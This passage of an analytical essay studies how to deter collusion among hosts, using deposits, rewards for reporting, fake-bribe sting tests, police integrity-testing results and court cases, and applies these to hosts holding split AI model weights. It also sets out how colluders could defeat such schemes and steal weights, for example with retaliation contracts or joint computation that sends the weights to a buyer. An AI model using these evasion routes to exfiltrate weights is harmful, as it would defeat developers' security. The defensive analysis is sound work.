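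Borrowing doesn't make this much easier. Kelkar and colleagues point out that an unsecured lender would bear the loss if the borrower's deposit were burned, so it has no reason to lend. This argument applies to small operators but not to a large cloud company, which could pay the deposit from its own reserves.

The colluders also have to trust each other. Suppose all five hold proof, and their contract burns 600 from each after an anonymous report. A host that gains 100 from the leak would lose 750 if one of its partners reported, so it should join only if it thinks the chance of a report is below 13%. In a group of ten, it could lose 1,500, so the chance must be below 7%, or less than 1% for each partner. The contract deters partners who calculate their profits, but it also increases the harm a careless or malicious partner can do to the others.

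Colluders can reduce this risk by letting only one of them hold the proof. The holder pays 600 into the retaliation contract, and if it reports, the contract pays 150 to each of the other four. They recover what they lost to the client and keep their gains. However, the holder may also be the only one with the secret. It could sell the secret and keep all the money, and the retaliation contract could not detect the sale. The others could ask for their 100 each in advance, but the holder would then need 1,000 in cash to make a profit of 100.

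A retaliation contract can also expose the plot. It has to read the client's contract to respond to a report, and investigators could search a public blockchain for programs that do this. A follower can also show the retaliation contract to the client before signing it. Companies might avoid these risks by relying on informal threats, such as ending a business relationship. Losing that relationship could easily outweigh the follower's gain of 20 from reporting.

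The client can make silence more expensive by accepting reports for longer, because the colluders have to keep their money locked up for the whole period. Suppose each of the five hosts pays the client a deposit of 1,000. A single proof-holder then has to lock up 4,000, which costs 240 a year at 6% interest and would use up the group's total gain of 500 in just over two years. The five hosts also lose 300 a year in interest on their deposits with the client, and they will expect the client to cover it.

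## Testing hosts with fake bribes

Colluders can punish a host under a retaliation contract only after the host has signed it and paid a deposit, so a host that reports a proposal before signing has no deposit there to lose. But ignoring the proposal is less trouble than reporting it, and accepting it may be worth far more. The client can make both choices riskier with sting offers, which are fake bribes that the client sends, or asks someone else to send, to find out whether a host accepts, refuses or reports them. If hosts can't tell fake offers from real ones, they have to treat every offer as a possible test.

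### How many offers need to be fake

Suppose that a host gains G by accepting a real offer and loses a penalty P by accepting a fake one. If a share s of all offers are fake, a host that accepts gains on average

(1 − s)G − sP

A host that refuses gets nothing, so refusing is better when this average is negative, which means

s > G/(G + P)

If the client pays a reward R for every report, the host compares the average with R instead of zero. It then does best to report when

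s > (G − R)/(G + P)

With G = 10 and P = 40, a host refuses once more than 10/50, or 20%, of offers are fake. A reward of 2 for reporting lowers this threshold to 8/50, or 16%. Without the reward, a host that would have refused anyway has no reason to report the offer, and the briber can try someone else.

Real offers are rare, so the client can reach these shares with few tests. The first condition requires more than G/P tests for every real offer, or more than one test for every four real offers in the example. The table sets the penalty at the deposit of 350 from the two-host example, leaves out the reward, and assumes that each host receives one real offer every ten years.

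| Gain from a real offer | Share of offers that must be fake | Tests per real offer | How often to test each host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 0.29 | Once in 35 years |
| 1,000 | 74% | 2.9 | Once in 3.5 years |
| 10,000 | 96.6% | 29 | About 3 times a year |
| 100,000 | 99.7% | 286 | About 29 times a year |

A deposit of 350 alone is far too small to deter a sale worth 10,000, but adding three tests a year can be enough if the host thinks real offers are rare. If the host expects one real offer a year, the client needs 29 tests a year to deter the same sale. Tests also work only if the fake bribes resemble real offers. If every fake bribe is for 1,000, a host that receives an offer of 10,000 knows that it is real.

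Testing can deter the ringleader even if most hosts never report. In the two-host example, a ringleader loses by proposing collusion once the chance of a report exceeds about 9%, so a programme that led one host in ten to report would be enough. This assumes that the ringleader loses its deposit after a report. To take the deposit when a proposal did not lead to collusion, the client would have to write a penalty for proposals into the contract and prove who made the proposal.

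### Running the tests

There appears to be no published proposal to test computing hosts with fake bribes, though a limited search could have missed one. The closest method is *SERENE* (2024), which checks the work of servers that take on tasks for nearby users. The user keeps a random selection of completed tasks and occasionally sends one to servers that have never seen it. If a server's answer differs from the recorded majority answer but matches another server's, the user concludes that servers are colluding and starts to isolate them. This method detects hosts that already collude, whereas a fake bribe would test how a host responds to an invitation to collude.

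A client could run sting offers as follows:

1. The client's contract with the hosts announces that there will be tests, and states what counts as failing and what it costs.
2. Before each test, the client publishes a hash of the details: the host, the date, the amount and a random number that stops anyone from guessing the rest.
3. A tester makes the offer through a channel that a real briber might use.
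4. The host has a fixed time, perhaps a week, to report it.
5. If the host fails, the client reveals the details behind the hash, and the contract takes the penalty. The client reveals the other tests much later.

Because of the hash, a ringleader reported by its partner can't claim to have been testing for the client, and the client can't later pass off a real offer as a test.

A fake bribe is most convincing when it comes from another host, since a real ringleader would also be a host. But if the target accepts, the tester has found a willing partner and can return later with a real proposal. An outsider posing as a buyer is safer, though hosts may learn that only outsiders send tests.

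A host that agrees to a fake bribe may be stalling while it prepares a report, so the client gets stronger evidence by waiting until the host hands over a share or pays into a colluders' contract. A host that refuses the bribe but doesn't report it has done less wrong, and a small fine or the loss of the reward seems enough. A host could also report an anonymous offer in case it is a test, then sell its share anyway in case the buyer is real. Handing over a share should therefore count as failing the test even if the host reported the offer, unless the client asked it to go along with the deal.

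**Paying for reports.** If the client pays for every report, a host can send itself anonymous bribes and collect the reward for each one. The client can prevent this by paying only for reports that match one of its own tests, but the share of fake offers must then exceed G/(G + P + R). In the example, this is 19.2%, compared with 16% when every report is paid. Also paying for reports of real offers that cost the briber its deposit would lower the required share. Paying right after a test would reveal to the host which offer was fake, so it is better to pay for the whole year at once.

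To avoid exposing the real secret during a test, the client can also split several worthless random numbers among the hosts and ask only for shares of those numbers. Hosts can't distinguish these shares from shares of the real secret. With two clouds, the tester can propose a wrong answer to a task that the client has already computed. The client should avoid tests that require a host to weaken its own security, for example by giving the tester remote access, because a real intruder could use the same opening.

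Cautious hosts may report everything, including ordinary business approaches. This is mostly what the client wants, but each report takes time to read. The client could ask for the original message or a recording, and charge a small fee for reports that contain no offer. It should also respond to reports of fake and real bribes the same way. If it investigates only the real ones, hosts will soon work out which were tests.

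### How a real briber could prove itself

Testing fails if real bribers can do something that the client can't copy. Paying in advance is the obvious candidate. Suppose that a briber hands over part of the money, A, before the host does anything. If the client copies this, a host that fails the test keeps A and loses P, so the share of fake offers must exceed

G/(G + P − A)

With A = 5, the share rises from 20% to 22%. If A is as large as the penalty, no share is high enough, because a host can accept every offer without losing money. A buyer willing to pay 10,000 could cancel out the deposit by putting down 350 in advance. The client can also require a host that fails the test to return the bribe, but it may need a court to collect more than the deposit.

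Paying first is also risky for the briber, since the host can keep the money and do nothing. The Colluder's contract that Dong and colleagues describe avoids this by holding the ringleader's money until the follower delivers. A client testing hosts can make the same offer. The client ties up as much money as a real ringleader would and loses only the bribe when a host fails the test, so the ringleader's payment is weak evidence that the bribe is real.

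A ringleader could instead reveal its own share. In the earlier example, host A would give B the point (1, 9), and B could combine it with its own point (2, 11) to get the secret, 7. A client that split the secret knows every share and could test B by sending the same point, but that would leak the secret. It could send a false point such as (1, 12), which gives 13 instead of 7. That works only if B can't check the result, for example against a published hash of the secret. Decoy secrets solve this, because the client can reveal genuine shares of a number that doesn't matter. When the threshold is high, the client could also reveal one share of the real secret, since a host with two of the ten required shares still learns nothing about it.

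The client can't test hosts with fake bribes in schemes that hide the shares from it to prevent framing, such as the one by Goyal and colleagues. Without a host's share, it can't pose convincingly as that host. The two-host hashing scheme has the same problem because the client deletes the hosts' strings. In that scheme, however, a ringleader that reveals its string lets its partner claim the 600.

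A more careful ringleader could use a designated-verifier proof, which convinces only its intended recipient because the recipient could have forged it. The ringleader would show that it holds a genuine share without revealing the share or leaving evidence. Only someone who knows the share could imitate this, so a client has to choose between protecting hosts from false evidence and testing them with this kind of offer.

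Personal trust is even harder to fake, because a tester can pretend to be a buyer but not an engineer's former colleague. Tests are therefore most useful against strangers and against hosts that know each other only as companies.

### Hiding the price of a bribe

Sting offers leave the host unsure who is making the offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) instead studies ways to leave the briber unsure how much to offer. In its model, an offender can bribe an inspector to destroy evidence. The inspector loses her pay if her superior discovers the false report, so better-paid inspectors demand larger bribes.

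Suppose that the crime is worth 10 to the offender, prosecution would cost the offender 40, and the superior discovers half of all false reports. An inspector who earns 20 loses 10 on average by taking a bribe, so she won't accept less than 10, which uses up the offender's whole gain. Paying every inspector 20 therefore deters the crime. Paying 20 to one inspector in four and nothing to the others is cheaper and also works, as long as the offender doesn't know which inspectors are paid. Every inspector would accept a bribe of 10, but that leaves the offender no profit. If the offender offers a tiny bribe instead, three in four inspectors accept it and the fourth prosecutes, which costs the offender 10 on average. Either way the crime earns nothing, and the average wage falls from 20 to 5. The best spread of wages under the paper's formula lowers it to about 2.7.

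Ortner and Chassang also show when random pay backfires. Inspectors may already differ in how reluctant they are to take bribes, which the offender also can't see. Random pay makes bribery harder if low reluctance is more common than high reluctance throughout the relevant range, but it makes bribery easier if high reluctance is more common, in which case a fixed wage is better. A client that knows little about its hosts can't be sure which case applies.

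The counterpart for hosts would be a secret reward for reporting that differs from host to host. A ringleader then could not be sure how much it had to share with its partner. But the method assumes that inspectors can't prove their pay to an offender, and smart contracts make such proofs easy. If the contract stores each reward as a sealed commitment, a host with a low reward can prove it to the ringleader by opening the commitment, and the two can agree on a price.

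Ortner and Chassang compare their best-paid inspectors to undercover police. In New York's Operation Ampscam, officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A client could similarly plant a host that reports every proposal. In the two-host example, if a ringleader picks its partner at random from 11 candidates and one of them secretly works for the client, the chance of a report is 1/11, just above the 9% that makes proposing unprofitable. The planted host takes no part in any bribe and never tempts anyone, so it avoids most of the legal problems of a sting.

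### What police forces have learned

Police forces have the longest experience with such tests. The Knapp Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York police from 1970 to 1972, recommended sting operations, according to *Police Integrity Testing* (2021), a guide by DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on police reform. In one typical test, a traffic officer stops an actor for speeding and the actor offers a bribe. The testers record whether the officer takes it and, if not, whether she reports it. In other tests, they leave valuables at a staged crime scene.

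The table gives results from U4's evidence review, *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*. Anyone can face a random test, while targeted tests are for officers already under suspicion.

| Programme | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, 1996–99, targeted | 90 | 37% failed, 27% passed, and the rest were inconclusive, abandoned or needed more investigation |
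| New York, 1996 review, random | 355, on 762 officers | No criminal failures, 7 breaches of procedure |
| New York, 1996 review, targeted | 45 | 12 criminal failures, 1 breach of procedure |
| Romania, 2007–10, both kinds | 118, on 136 employees | 28% failed |
| Romania, 2011–13, both kinds | 206, on 239 employees | 16% failed |
| Hungary, ten years | 8,830 | 137 led to criminal or administrative proceedings |

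The New York review concluded that the random tests weren't worth their cost. This is less discouraging for a client, because random tests are meant to deter, and a programme could catch nobody either because it deterred everyone or because everyone recognised the tests. DCAF reports that in 15 of 40 random tests from 1996, the officers didn't seem to notice the cash, drugs or property. The most elaborate scenarios were used in 3% of random tests, compared with 36% of targeted ones. Officers were alone in 18% of random tests, compared with 67% of targeted ones, and an officer with colleagues around is less likely to take a bribe. A client that writes to a host's general inbox would have the same problem.

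Romania's failure rate may also have fallen either because employees became more honest or because they got better at spotting tests. In Hungary, some traffic police adapted by demanding bribes from foreign drivers, who were less likely to be undercover officers. A host might similarly deal only with buyers the client couldn't imitate. If hosts recognise four tests in five, the client needs five times as many. For a sale worth 10,000, that means about 14 tests a year instead of three.

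The clearest measured effect is on reporting. Moldovan officials reported 18 bribe offers and similar approaches in the first seven and a half months of 2014, before the country's testing law took effect, and 158 in the remaining four and a half. The monthly rate rose almost fifteenfold, from 2.4 to 35. The anti-corruption agency also ran 472 training sessions on how to respond to bribe offers, so the law wasn't the only change. DCAF, citing a 2013 source, gives a rise of only 58% in internal reports. Reports of attempted bribery also rose substantially in New York after testing began.

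Some of these reports must concern the tests, and the total doesn't show how much bribery goes on. Ortner and Chassang prove that when a policy changes, reports can rise or fall whether crime rises or falls. A client that runs its own tests has a better measure, because it knows how many fake offers it sent and can count how many of them hosts reported. A small number of tests still limits what it can learn. A host that would fail 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 tests in a row.

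The tests also cause problems inside an organisation. U4 mentions New York officers who became nervous about handling valuables, and Australian agencies that thought random testing damaged morale. DCAF warns that officers can misuse tests to discredit rivals, and recommends outside supervision. It adds that clearly explaining the tests' purpose and limits to all staff can protect morale. In New South Wales, clues from tests helped the police identify 96 management problems, so a failed test may point to a weak procedure as well as a dishonest employee.

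### Offers that the recipients reported

Police tests show how people respond to deliberate temptation. There are also a few cases in which a company or employee refused a genuine offer and kept the evidence, and these show what happens next.

Around 1 February 1982, Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, called Howard Putnam, the head of Braniff Airways. The airlines were in a price war at Dallas/Fort Worth airport. Braniff had cut its fares the previous November, and American was losing about $12 million a month by matching them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement*. The department's *Complaint* (1983) quotes Crandall's proposal: "Raise your goddamn fares twenty percent. I'll raise mine the next morning." Putnam replied that they couldn't talk about pricing. He had recorded the call and gave the tape to the government, according to LexPlug,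 a site that summarises court cases.

Because Putnam refused, there was no agreement that the government could prosecute. It sued for attempted monopolisation instead, which was possible because the airlines were so large. Together they had 76% of the airport's flights, according to Quimbee's *United States v. American Airlines, Inc*. The trial court dismissed the case for failing to describe an offence, but an appeals court revived it in 1984, in an opinion by Judge Davis. The parties then settled without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (1985).

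The government had asked the court to bar Crandall for two years from any job with responsibility for prices, but under the settlement he stayed at American, where he had become chairman, and agreed not to discuss fares with managers of other airlines. Braniff had filed for bankruptcy protection three months after the call. The recording was enough to establish who had proposed what, but Crandall lost far less than a ringleader that forfeits a deposit.

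The Federal Trade Commission has since pursued invitations to collude under a broader law against unfair competition, which doesn't require a large market share or an acceptance. In 2010, it accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting its rival Budget to raise prices, and U-Haul settled. These cases usually end in an order not to repeat the invitation. A counter-collusion contract could go further by taking the ringleader's deposit just for making the proposal.

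In the summer of 2020, Egor Kriuchkov travelled from Russia to Nevada to recruit an employee of a company that Fortune (2020) identifies as Tesla. The two had met in 2016. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2020), Kriuchkov spent several days on outings with the employee and his friends, then offered the employee $500,000 to install malware on the company's network. Kriuchkov's group would then steal data and demand a ransom. By 18 August the offer had risen to $1 million.

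The negotiations were partly about how to prove good faith. Kriuchkov first suggested paying part of the money in advance, and an associate discussed a security deposit held by a guarantor. Kriuchkov then said that the group had never paid in advance and wouldn't do so now. Three days later, he told the employee to wait for a transfer in bitcoin before doing anything. Even professional criminals with a million dollars to spend hesitated to pay first, which suggests that clients sending fake bribes may not often have to imitate large advance payments.

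By then the employee had told the company, which contacted the FBI. The complaint says he neither asked for nor was offered payment for reporting, and acted out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to his employer. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* credits the company's quick response with stopping the plot. According to the Butler Eagle (2021), a judge sentenced him to ten months, which he had already served, and about $14,825 in restitution.

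The case shows that some people will report a million-dollar bribe without being paid to. It doesn't show how many, because the public hears only about the offers that someone reports. Kriuchkov told the employee that his group had carried out similar projects at other companies, which, if true, means that other employees had accepted bribes.

### Entrapment and consent

In the United States, a defendant can plead entrapment if government agents induced her to commit a crime she wasn't otherwise disposed to commit. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), agents had written to a man under false names for 26 months before he ordered illegal material. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government hadn't proved that he was ready to break the law before it first approached him. The government can defend a single offer much more easily if the defendant promptly accepted it.

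The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the police stayed essentially passive or incited the crime. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), it found a drug dealer's trial unfair because undercover officers had prompted the sale. It reached the same conclusion in *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008), where an anti-corruption officer had pressed a prosecutor to take a bribe. A test that makes one offer and accepts a refusal is closer to what the court permits than one that raises the bribe each time the host refuses.

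These rules limit criminal prosecutions by the state. A private client that keeps a deposit under a contract isn't prosecuting anyone, so a host normally can't use entrapment as a defence. The rules matter if the client runs the test with the police or wants them to prosecute afterwards. The client may also need legal protection, because offering a bribe can be a crime even when the offer is fake. U4 explains that New South Wales changed several laws to authorise tests and protect the people who carry them out.

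A client can reduce these difficulties by getting the hosts' consent in advance. The hosts know their contract when they pay their deposits, so the client can state in it that it will make fake offers, the maximum number, and what a host must do when it receives one. Telling hosts about the tests doesn't spoil them, because the tests deter collusion only if hosts expect them. But a company's consent doesn't necessarily cover its employees. A tester who approaches an engineer at home may breach privacy or employment law even if her employer has consented.

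Governments have set limits on testing after objections. Romania ran its tests under secret ministerial orders until 2011, when criticism during its integration into the European Union led to a law with public rules and a ban on provoking offences. Moldova's constitutional court struck down parts of the country's testing law in 2015, partly because they failed to uphold the presumption of innocence, and parliament amended the law the next year. In Hungary, testers must send a detailed plan to a prosecutor, who has two working days to approve it. In a counter-collusion contract, the third party that settles disputes could approve test plans.

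Outside approval matters more here than in the police, because a client that keeps the deposit of 350 when a host fails has a reason to make its offers as tempting as possible. The contract can remove this incentive by burning the penalty or dividing it among the other hosts. The penalty may also be too large to enforce, since courts in many countries reject contractual penalties far out of proportion to the interest they protect, and a failed test has harmed nobody. A smart contract would take the deposit regardless, but the host could still sue to get it back.

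## Applying the scheme to hosts that hold shares of AI model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. A developer that rents computers from other companies could split the weights among several hosts that run the model jointly, so that no host has a complete copy. The developer is then the client, and it again depends on the hosts not pooling their shares.

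### How several hosts can run one model

The most thorough method is to secret-share every weight. Suppose a weight is 7 and three hosts hold 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7. (Real shares are random numbers from a fixed range, so two of them reveal nothing.) To multiply the weight by an input of 2, each host multiplies its own share, giving 24, −18 and 8, which add up to the right answer, 14. But a model also needs other operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. If each host did that alone, the results would add up to 32 instead of 14. The hosts have to work through these steps together, and *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) identifies them as the main remaining overhead in systems that run on graphics processors.

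Their own system is 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the previous best of its kind. Two servers take about 3 seconds for one pass of BERT-large, a 2018 language model with about 340 million parameters. Each pass also uses up 37 GB of keys that someone has to prepare in advance. By default, the system treats the weights as public and hides only the user's input. Its security also depends on the servers following the protocol. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for language models that protects against servers that don't.

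Larger models are much slower. *Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three hosts needed just under five minutes to generate one token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B. (This is not the team that designed the Traitor's contract.) A 500-token answer would take about 40 hours at that speed. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, still gives about five minutes per token for a model of this size and finds that most tests stop at models the size of BERT. Adding hosts slows the models further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small models took under a second with two hosts and several seconds with five, even without network delays.

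*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that works on a much larger model, Llama 2-70B, and needs 179 MB of storage on the user's machine instead of 140 GB. However, the protocol is for models that anyone can download, so it doesn't have to hide the weights.

Splitting a model by layers adds far less overhead. One host runs the first block of layers and passes the result to the next host, which runs the second. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, use this arrangement for models that many participants train and run together. A participant could collect every block by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so their system regularly alters the blocks. In a simplified version, one host multiplies the numbers it passes on by 5, and the next host divides them by 5.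 The model's output stays the same, but a block copied before the change no longer works with a block copied after it. In tests on models with up to about a billion parameters, making such changes every 30 seconds added 3% to response time and 10% to memory use.

Suppose an attacker controls 1% of the computers and a model has eight blocks, each on one computer. By the paper's approximations, the attacker could expect to collect all eight blocks within about 100 time steps if the blocks stayed compatible. With the changes, its chance of getting eight compatible blocks is about one in 16 billion.

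The calculation assumes that any group of attackers is small. Three hosts that each run a third of the layers could get the whole model by copying their blocks at the same moment. Two of them would still get two-thirds of the layers in readable form, whereas two hosts with secret shares would learn nothing.

Trusted hardware avoids splitting the weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in sealed areas of ordinary processors. Throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%. But this puts the whole model on one host's machine, and the developer has to trust the chip.

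Secret-shared inference is therefore still too slow for a commercial service with a large model. A developer can instead give each host some of the layers, or use secret sharing only for storage by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among the hosts.

### What changes when the secret is a model

A wallet owner who learns in time that her key has leaked can move her money to a new wallet. A developer whose weights leak has no similar remedy, because it can't alter or recall a copy that someone else holds. Sending a 140 GB model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than two minutes. According to *CloakLM* (2026), which presents a system for hiding weights in a processor's memory, a competitor can reuse, fine-tune or serve stolen weights at negligible marginal cost.

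With snitching, a host can prove a leak only once it has everything it needs to rebuild the secret, which is too late to protect the weights.

A reporter can also collect the reward and keep its copy of the weights, since no program can check that the reporter has deleted every file. The developer could hold back the reward for three years and cancel it if the weights appear elsewhere. At 6% interest, a reward of 100 would then be worth only 84 on the day of the report. An honest reporter could also lose the reward if another colluder published the weights out of spite.

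False reports are harder to rule out as well. A developer normally keeps its own copy of the weights, so a reporter's knowledge of them doesn't prove that hosts colluded. Accepting reports only from hosts doesn't solve this, since the developer could give one host the weights and split the reward with it. Kelkar and colleagues raise the same problem for owners who store only a backup of a wallet key with the hosts, and leave it to future work.

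One possible solution is to make a reporter prove that it knows another host's share, and to create the shares so that the developer never sees them. Goyal and colleagues do this in their tracing scheme. But if the weights are the sum of three shares, a developer helped by two dishonest hosts could still calculate the third host's share.

### Can hosts compute with snitching shares?

Snitching makes it hard for hosts to combine their shares in a joint computation, including joint inference. Kelkar and colleagues note that hosts holding a wallet's key as shares of this kind can't sign a payment together without first revealing the key to at least one of them.

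No published result appears to settle this for model weights, but the same reasoning should apply. If hosts can run the model on their shares, they can also use those shares to run a program that outputs the weights in a form only a buyer can read. No host would see the weights, so none would have anything to report. Paying hosts to report collusion therefore probably won't work if their shares can be used for joint inference.

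Rationing the hosts' keys may not help prevent collusion. In a system like FuseFSS, the developer could prepare the one-time keys itself and supply only enough for the requests it has approved. But dishonest hosts could generate their own keys with a slower protocol, or send their shares to the buyer.

Snitching could still protect stored weights. At the speeds in the earlier two-host example, about an hour and three-quarters of hashing by the client would impose a two-year delay on colluders who hide their strings from each other. That much hashing is acceptable for a model that the client loads once a month. The scheme does not protect weights in use while the model is running.

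The contract that Gong and colleagues designed for verifiable secret sharing doesn't depend on how the hosts collude. It pays the first party that proves it knows something non-trivial about the secret. Like their scheme for private information retrieval, it needs at least two rational hosts, so with three hosts it can tolerate one that is malicious. It fails if only the buyer sees the weights. A contract for AI models would also have to define "non-trivial" carefully, because a host could fake evidence of collusion by using attacks like those Zhou and colleagues describe, which steal proprietary weights through a model's public interface.

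### An example with three hosts

All the inputs in this example are assumptions. A buyer will pay $300 million for a copy of the weights, all three hosts are needed to rebuild them, and the hosts would split the money equally. Capital costs 6% a year. The developer uses the one-report mechanism, with γ set at $50 million, and at least one colluder can prove the theft.

| Quantity | Calculation | Millions of dollars |
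|---|---|---|
| Each host's gain from the theft, V | 300 / 3 | 100 |
| Deposit per host | V + γ | 150 |
| Yearly cost of locking up all three deposits | 6% of 450 | 27 |
| Payment for a single report | 3 × 150 | 450 |
| Reporter's gain after losing its own deposit | 450 − 150 | 300 |
| Largest retaliation deposit that the mechanism withstands | (3 − 1) × 50 | 100 |
| Retaliation deposit that always defeats it | (3 − 1) × 150 | 300 |

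If only one colluder holds the proof, it needs just over $100 million to guarantee that it will share the reward, or $300 million to guarantee its silence.

A company that can afford a $150 million deposit can probably find another $100 million, and hosts with little spare cash couldn't pay the deposit.

Burning part of the money to prevent staged reports would raise each host's deposit to $200 million and the yearly cost to $36 million. A $100 million retaliation deposit would then be enough to enforce silence.

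Accepting reports for longer doesn't help much either. Locking up $300 million costs $18 million a year in interest, which would take nearly 17 years to use up the colluders' gain, and by then the model would be long out of date.

The hosts can also sell the same copy more than once. If two buyers each pay $300 million, each host gains $200 million, so a deposit of $150 million is too small. The price may also change, for example when someone discovers a new use for the model or a rival releases a better one. Kelkar and colleagues suggest that good mechanisms may be impossible when the gain from collusion can jump. The developer could ask the hosts to increase their deposits, but the hosts might sell the weights first.

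### Paying for reports of a proposal

The main reward should go to reports of proposals. If a host reports a proposal before anyone has sent a share, the weights stay secret and the host has no copy to keep. It has also paid nothing into a retaliation contract and has probably committed no crime. A host that reports a finished theft confesses to taking part in it, and the developer can't promise that prosecutors will be lenient.

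There is little theory on how large this reward should be. Kelkar and colleagues analyse a game that starts with a group already large enough to collude, and they leave it to later work to explain how such groups form.

Proving a proposal is also harder than proving a theft, because a ringleader may say nothing in writing.

| Evidence | What it can show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Messages or a recorded call | The terms, and perhaps who offered them | The reporter may have forged them, or the speaker may not represent the company |
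| Money in a colluders' contract on a blockchain | Someone has paid for a deal | An account number doesn't identify its owner |
| An offer signed with the ringleader's key | The offer came from someone with that key | A careful ringleader won't sign |
| The ringleader's share | The share has left the ringleader's machines | An intruder may have stolen it, and part of the secret is now exposed |

A program can check a signature, a payment or a share against public records, but an arbitrator would have to judge most other evidence.

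Suppose that the ringleader in the example loses its $150 million deposit when an arbitrator upholds a report, and that the arbitrator upholds a fraction u of true reports. A host that expects the third host to join the plot would gain $100 million by joining too. The reward R must therefore satisfy

u × R > 100

R must also stay below 150, or two hosts could profit by staging a proposal. Both conditions can hold only if u is above two-thirds. If arbitrators uphold only half of true reports, the deposit must exceed $200 million.

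Distrust among the hosts makes this easier. If a host thinks there is a 20% chance that the third host will successfully report the plot, joining is worth 0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $150 million = $50 million. The arbitrator then needs to uphold only a little more than a third of true reports.

The contract also has to fine hosts that file false reports. With a reward of $140 million and an arbitrator that upholds 5% of false reports, a false report earns $7 million on average before any fine. A fine of $7.4 million on rejected reports removes this profit. Honest hosts that fail to convince the arbitrator also pay the fine, so the success rate they need for reporting to be worthwhile rises from about 71% to 73%.

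The ringleader has to persuade two partners, either of which could report the attempt. If the arbitrator upholds three-quarters of true reports, the ringleader loses money on average by proposing collusion once each partner is more than 27% likely to report. In the two-host computing example, a 9% chance was enough, because the ringleader stood to gain much less relative to its deposit. Sting offers could help raise the chance of a report.

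A large reward for reporting a finished theft would undermine this arrangement. A host that received a proposal could earn at most $140 million by reporting it immediately. If it waited until the theft was complete, it could gain $300 million and keep a copy of the weights. The developer should therefore pay much less for late reports. But this gives hosts less reason to report a plot once it has begun, so the contract depends heavily on someone reporting the first approach.

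### Governments, intruders and lone employees

A government may want a model for reasons unrelated to profit. If the hosts are sure that someone will report the sale, the government would have to offer each of them more than $150 million. Deposits make the theft more expensive, but a rich enough buyer can still pay. Deterring a bribe of $1 billion per host would require deposits of more than $1 billion each, and locking up all three would cost more than $180 million a year.

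A court or security agency might also order a host to hand over its share and forbid it to tell anyone. The host then has no real choice, so a reward for reporting makes little difference. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing hosts in three countries, since one government could then compel only one of them and would have to bribe or hack the others. However, any of the three governments could shut the model down by ordering the host in its country to stop work.

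A contract must also specify what happens to the deposit of a host that is legally compelled to hand over its share. If any host that produces a legal order can keep its deposit, a friendly government could issue an order to disguise a voluntary sale. If compelled hosts lose their deposits, hosts carry a risk they can't control and will charge for it.

An intruder who breaks into all three hosts has no partner to report the theft, and might collect the reward at the expense of hosts that had not colluded. Assuming a 1% chance of this each year, each host's expected loss is $1.5 million a year. That gives the hosts a reason to spend more on security, but they may all run the same software and have the same flaws.

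Isolation is a more direct defence against intruders. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) places weights in enclaves, which are isolated networks that each occupy a single facility and limit outgoing data. If the limit were 1 MB a second, an intruder would need about 39 hours to copy a 140 GB model, which gives defenders time to notice. The standard doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves, so hosts in separate facilities could hardly run a split model under it, and a developer may have to choose between isolating the weights and dividing them.

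An employee acting alone at one host can steal only that host's part, which is useless by itself if it is a secret share but readable if it is a block of layers. The developer's own staff may be a greater danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that many teams work on a large model, so many people have access to its weights. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, for as long as they need it, and monitoring how they use it. An employee who copies the model before the developer splits it has no partner who could report her. The method of Long and colleagues reduces this risk because it also divides the model during training, so no participant ever has a complete copy.

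### Deposits compared with other penalties

A contractual penalty doesn't tie up money in advance. If the developer has a 25% chance of collecting a $600 million penalty, the host's expected loss is $150 million, the same as if it were certain to lose a deposit of that size. The penalty saves the host $9 million a year in interest. But the developer may have to sue for years, the host may go bankrupt, and a court may refuse to enforce such a large penalty.

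A bank guarantee is a compromise in which a bank promises to pay if the host breaks the contract. At an assumed fee of 1.5%, a $150 million guarantee would cost $2.25 million a year. The bank would also have its own reason to examine the host.

A deposit threatens only the host, and a buyer can reimburse the host for losing it. Criminal law can reach the employees who carry out the theft, and a buyer can't serve their prison sentences for them. Prosecution is much less of a threat, though, when the buyer is the host's own government.

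A deposit has the advantage of setting aside the reward money in advance. For model weights, the best arrangement may be a deposit large enough to fund the reward for reporting a proposal to collude, backed by a larger contractual penalty and the threat of prosecution.

No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to pay hosts of AI model weights to report collusion, though a limited search could have missed one. Long and colleagues come closest. They want to build financial incentives into models that no participant can copy, but these incentives share the model's revenue among the people who helped train it. Kelkar and colleagues apply their reporting scheme to wallets, random-number services and credentials. The gap fits a wider pattern in Zhou and colleagues' survey, where 44.2% of the studies concentrate on how models behave and only 13.3% deal with accountability, availability and cost, or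 whether customers get the service they paid for.
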